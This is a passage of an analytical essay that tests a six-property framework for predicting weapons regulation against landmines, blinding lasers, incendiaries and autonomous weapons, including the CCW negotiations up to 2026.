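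In December 2025 the second Trump administration lifted the restrictions again. The memo from the Department of War (2025), the renamed Defense Department, removes all geographic limits and lets senior regional commanders authorise the use of mines. It cites the same advantages that Watts had described ten years earlier: mines slow attackers, steer them into the defenders' fire and reduce the number of troops needed. But the interim policy attached to the memo still requires mines to destroy themselves within 30 days and to have a back-up that deactivates them. The department also promises in the policy to follow the CCW's 1996 mine protocol. The memo set a 90-day deadline for a final policy, and the interim rules were to apply until the secretary signed one.

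The cluster munitions convention grew from 93 parties in 2015 to more than 110, but Lithuania left in March 2025. The United States moved further from the convention in 2017, when, as Army Technology reported, it ended a longstanding policy of not using unreliable cluster munitions and of destroying its stocks. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, warned of new threats that States would buy and spread these weapons.

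This record supports part of Watts's claim about campaigns. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines, which means many parties gave up weapons they had. The stigma also seems to have restrained some States outside the treaty. Abramson notes that although the United States stayed out, its forces used banned mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002.

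The withdrawals suggest a limit to what campaigning can do. Five governments saw a greater threat from Russia and so placed more value on mines, although the case against mines had not weakened. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest figure since 2020. More than 100 Nobel laureates were among those who expressed concern about the withdrawals. Notoriety may persuade a State to give up an effective weapon only while it does not expect to need it. But Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, so the threat alone does not explain the withdrawals.

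### Weighing the six properties

Watts offers no formula for weighing the six properties. He suggests that their balance decides the outcome, so strong signs that a weapon tolerates regulation may outweigh weaker signs that it resists. He also warns that a weapon can resist a ban and still tolerate limits, as landmines do in American policy. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws on the 1996 mine protocol to argue that limits are more likely than a ban to win compliance from the United States, China and Russia. However, Russia is a party to that protocol and still uses mines on a large scale.

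Axworthy's invitation illustrates Watts's concession that timing and personalities can settle the outcome. A more cautious minister might have closed the 1996 conference with a statement of concern instead, even though the mine's six properties would have been the same.

Comparing blinding lasers with incendiaries shows how the weighing might work. An asterisk marks a rating that is not Watts's own but follows from his account or from general history.

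| Property | Blinding lasers | Incendiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Low: they reach nothing that other direct-fire weapons cannot | High: they reach troops in bunkers and caves |
| Novelty | High: Watts lists them among the new weapons | Low*: armies have used fire since antiquity |
| Deployment | None at the time of the ban | Wide* in earlier wars, though apparently reduced later |
| Medical compatibility | Very low: no treatment restores sight | Low*: burns need intensive care |
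| Disruptiveness | Low*: they threatened no military order | Low*: strong armies used them as readily as weak ones |
| Notoriety | Moderate*: experts and the Red Cross led the opposition | High*: the UN General Assembly deplored napalm in 1972 |
| Result | Ban in 1995 | Limits on use in 1980 |

Disruptiveness does not distinguish lasers from incendiaries. Medical compatibility favours regulating both, though lasers more strongly. Notoriety would favour a stricter rule for incendiaries, which provoked the wider protest but received the weaker rule. Novelty cannot explain the difference because Watts does not consistently treat it as making regulation more or less likely. Only effectiveness and deployment favour both banning lasers and keeping incendiaries, and a single comparison cannot show which mattered more.

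States refused to ban blinding lasers in the original CCW negotiations but agreed to do so in 1995. No army had fielded the weapon at either date, and its effect on the eye had not changed. In the meantime, experts had gathered medical evidence and negotiators had found wording that protected other military lasers. The six properties may help explain why a ban was possible, but not why states took so long to agree to one.

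Watts drew the six properties from the cases they are supposed to explain, and having so many properties makes this problem worse. If an analyst rates each one as simply high or low, there are 64 possible combinations, and the survey covers only thirteen weapons. The analyst can also choose the weights after seeing the result. This much freedom makes it very likely that the framework will fit past cases.

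The later withdrawals from the mine ban are a case on which to test Watts's framework. From his emphasis on effectiveness, a forecaster would have expected trouble among States that feared an invasion, but from his claim about lobbying, the same forecaster would have expected the ban to keep its members. The framework could have accommodated either result because it does not specify which consideration should prevail. To test it properly, a forecaster would have to fix the ratings, the weights and the measure of success before States decided.

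## How the framework was applied to autonomous weapons and received by other scholars

In 2016, Watts applied his model to autonomous weapons in the *Temple International and Comparative Law Journal*, before States had reached any decision on them. He found signs of both tolerance and resistance, but judged the signs of resistance stronger, "especially uncertainty as to effectiveness". He concluded that States were unlikely in the immediate future to accept either a pre-emptive ban or any specific regulation with meaningful ratification.

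Watts counted uncertainty about a weapon's effectiveness as a sign that it will resist regulation, which is surprising given his 2015 article. There he had argued that States keep weapons they know to be effective and give up those of little use. By that reasoning, States might either keep or give up a weapon of unknown value, and in 1899 they banned gas projectiles without knowing how well they would work. Counting uncertainty as a sign of resistance does fit his remark that governments now prefer to wait and see. But if States resist rules on untested weapons as well as on weapons that work, the effectiveness criterion predicts resistance for almost every new weapon.

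### The six properties, one by one

In 2020, Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy discussed each property in turn in *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law*. All three then taught law at West Point, where Watts now works.

Reeves and colleagues expected autonomous weapons to aim more accurately than people, react faster and operate for long periods without rest. The weapons could also work where communications are poor, which would let armies operate in areas otherwise closed to them. States able to build them would therefore be reluctant to accept limits. Watts also took effectiveness as a sign that a weapon would resist regulation, but he had stressed how little anyone knew about the usefulness of autonomous weapons.

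They could not tell whether the weapons' novelty made regulation more or less likely. Deployment was also hard to judge because it depended on what counted as an autonomous weapon. They cited a report that at least 30 countries had weapons that could choose their own targets, mostly defensive systems under human supervision. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars. The US Army's ATLAS programme aimed to let combat vehicles find and engage targets at least three times as fast as crews could by hand. Yet in their view no State had fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

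Medical compatibility gave no support to regulation. A machine that fires ordinary ammunition causes ordinary wounds.

Reeves and colleagues departed from Watts on disruptiveness, which he treats as a strong sign that a weapon will resist regulation because leading powers have usually failed to outlaw disruptive weapons. They stressed that strong powers have been willing to accept rules on weapons that threaten their position. If small countries or armed groups might acquire autonomous weapons, the major powers might support limits on selling and transferring them. The article's account of the Islamic State group shows why major powers might worry. In 2017 the group used modified drones, built partly from commercial parts, to carry out from 60 to more than 100 bombing attacks a month in Iraq and Syria.

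These two readings of history are compatible if they concern different kinds of rule. Limits on transfers can work if the main suppliers agree, but a ban on use also needs the consent of the weaker States that the weapon would help.

Notoriety favoured regulation. In a 2018 Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61 per cent of respondents in 26 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons and 22 per cent supported it. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more supportive when they understood that the weapons would protect US troops. The withdrawals from the mine ban suggest that governments also found a stigmatised weapon more acceptable once they felt threatened.

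In this analysis, only effectiveness clearly suggested that autonomous weapons would resist regulation. Medical compatibility gave no reason to regulate them, novelty and deployment gave no clear indication, and disruptiveness and notoriety gave some grounds for expecting rules. Reeves and colleagues nevertheless concluded that attempts to regulate the weapons might well fail. They did not explain why effectiveness should outweigh the other factors. They also had reasons outside the framework, including the lack of an agreed definition and the United States' reluctance to accept limits on its fighting power.

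### Whether autonomous weapons are one kind of weapon

There appears to be little explicit published criticism of Watts's framework. Reeves and colleagues raise two difficulties in a footnote. The first is that most of his examples are attempts at a complete ban, while an agreement on autonomous weapons would more likely set limits. This is only partly fair, since his survey also covers limits on submarines, incendiaries and mines.

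Their second, more serious point is that one set of ratings cannot describe all autonomous weapons. Watts studied individual weapons, but "autonomous weapons" could include aircraft, missile defences and drones. A ship's system for shooting down incoming missiles may be widely deployed and cause little public concern, while a drone that hunts people may be rare and widely feared.

The choice of definition makes this worse. The American definition depends only on whether a person must still intervene after activation. Britain's 2018 definition required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Many armies already had autonomous weapons in 2020 by the American definition, but probably none did by the British one. A forecaster could therefore rate deployment as wide or as zero depending only on the definition used.

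In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer says most people expect the proposed law to create a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, not to prohibit a category of weapons. This raises a further problem for the framework. Such a duty would regulate how people use many different weapons, so the wounds those weapons cause, or their ancestry, would be of little help in predicting whether States will accept it.

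### Crootof's eight conditions

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) drew on much the same history as Watts but produced a different list, of eight conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. Crootof defined a successful ban as one that States adopt and that limits the weapon's use. The article's account of what makes a ban succeed does not cite Watts, although both scholars used the work of Hays Parks and Eric Jensen.

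| Condition for a successful ban | Finding for autonomous weapons in 2015 | Closest of the six properties |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon causes unnecessary suffering | Not inherently: a robot's bullet wounds like a soldier's | Medical compatibility |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | No: armies can direct and control existing systems | None |
| It is ineffective | No: it is useful where people react too slowly | Effectiveness |
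| Other means can do the same job | Often not | Effectiveness |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Unlikely: its possible uses are poorly understood | None |
| Earlier rules cover similar weapons | None directly relevant | None |
| The public and campaigners are engaged | Yes: a strong campaign exists | Notoriety |
| Enough States are committed | No: few had called for a ban | None |

Only the campaign favoured a ban, though Crootof noted that the weapons already in service had provoked no great outcry. Crootof counted these weapons as autonomous because they could independently select and engage targets. They included armed sentries reportedly guarding Israeli, Russian and South Korean borders and bases, and Chinese and Russian sea mines that determine when to release a torpedo.

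Watts's and Crootof's lists agree about effectiveness and public pressure but differ on unnecessary suffering. Watts counts it among the primary indicators of success, while Crootof doubts that invoking it adds much to a ban's chances, because campaigners have said that nearly every weapon they wanted to prohibit causes it.

Crootof's condition about clarity concerns the wording of a rule, which Watts's six properties leave out. It helps explain why States accepted the blinding laser ban only after negotiators had found wording that spared other military lasers. Crootof saw a dilemma in defining autonomous weapons for a ban. States may sign a ban that covers only machines far more advanced than today's, but it will do little, and they will refuse one that covers weapons they already rely on.

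The condition about State commitment is less useful for forecasting, because whether States will commit is largely what a forecaster wants to know. Crootof calls State commitment the best indicator of success because no ban is possible without it.

Crootof also shows why dividing bans into successes and failures is too crude. Crootof ranks adopted bans roughly from least to most effective, and asks whether success means many parties, the right parties, compliance or stigma. Earlier rules count as a condition because they can prepare the way for stronger ones. Gas, for example, would look regulation-resistant if judged by the First World War alone, but looks more tolerant over a century. Early rules do not always help, however, as the balloon declaration showed.

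Because a ban looked unlikely, Crootof recommended a framework treaty to which States could add detailed rules later. One possible rule would require a weapon to contact its operator periodically and shut down unless the operator renewed approval.

### The forecast against ten years of diplomacy

States began discussing autonomous weapons at an informal CCW meeting in May 2014, where five called for a ban, by one count that Crootof cites. A formal group of government experts has met since 2017. According to Reeves and colleagues, at least 26 States came to support a ban, while the United States, Britain and Russia argued that any new treaty would be unnecessary and premature. Jensen had taken a similar position in his 2015 companion article to Watts's. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules at the CCW's review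 conference in December 2021.

Supporters of a treaty had more success at the UN General Assembly, where no State has a veto. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported that 161 States supported a 2024 resolution urging the experts to finish their work quickly. The next year, 156 States backed a resolution asking the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Neither resolution created binding rules on the weapons.

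The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, they agreed on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding.

Support for going further was growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 States ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, up from 42 a year earlier. The campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave its count midway through the review conference in November.

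Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how that support failed to produce a mandate for a treaty. Løvold, who favours binding rules, reported that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On the Thursday evening the draft still contained "negotiate", with "consider and formulate" as an alternative. By Friday afternoon the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and after midnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still proposed to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

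The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that the conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons the law already forbids and which it could regulate. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

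Watts's forecast has held for ten years, but it was a fairly safe one. The CCW has produced only five protocols since 1980, the latest in 2003, and any party can block another, so a forecaster could have made the same prediction without knowing anything about autonomous weapons.

The pattern of opposition is better evidence for the framework. The New Indian Express reports that most States favoured a binding agreement, while countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. One would expect this from Watts's emphasis on effectiveness and deployment, since these governments have the most to give up.

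States that want a treaty could now negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for mines and cluster munitions, and Løvold urges them to do so. Even if many States joined, Watts's forecast could still hold, because he predicted that *meaningful* ratification would be lacking, and for him that depends above all on the militarily significant States.

### What has changed since 2016

Deployment has changed most clearly. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, said in November 2026 that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", was in use on the battlefield. Her description is broader than the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because it could include software that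 suggests targets but leaves the decision to a person. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) said only that arms with minimal human oversight "may become common on battlefields".

The extent to which autonomous weapons have been used is hard to establish, partly because, as Crootof pointed out in 2015, an outside observer often cannot tell whether a weapon chose its own target or a person approved the choice. Reports about South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun already conflicted on this point. The same difficulty would make violations of a ban hard to prove.

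Wider deployment should make a ban harder to achieve, and software may be harder to give up than older weapons. Parties to the mine ban could count and destroy their stocks, but the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* argues that algorithmic targeting spreads through software, military doctrine and supply chains, and that armies will probably find it much harder to remove.

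Use in war should also have reduced the uncertainty about effectiveness that Watts stressed in 2016. If that uncertainty had been the main obstacle to regulation, resistance should have weakened as armies gained experience, but the United States and Russia were still resisting in 2026. They may now be protecting weapons they know are useful, but then the framework explains the same refusal first by uncertainty about the weapons' usefulness and later by confidence in it. Use also doesn't prove that a weapon is decisive, as the history of gas shows.

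Novelty has probably declined as armies have become used to autonomous weapons, and medical compatibility has not changed. Notoriety may have grown, judging by the campaign's success with governments. Five States wanted a complete ban in 2014, and 98 supported a binding instrument in 2026. The two positions are not directly comparable, but the increase is too large to be explained entirely by the difference between them.

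Some of these changes favor a ban and others work against it, but they conflict less over limits on use. Some of the drafts in November 2026 stayed close to existing law, much as the 1980 landmine rules had to military doctrine. Løvold describes a version in which the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Russia still would not agree to negotiate.
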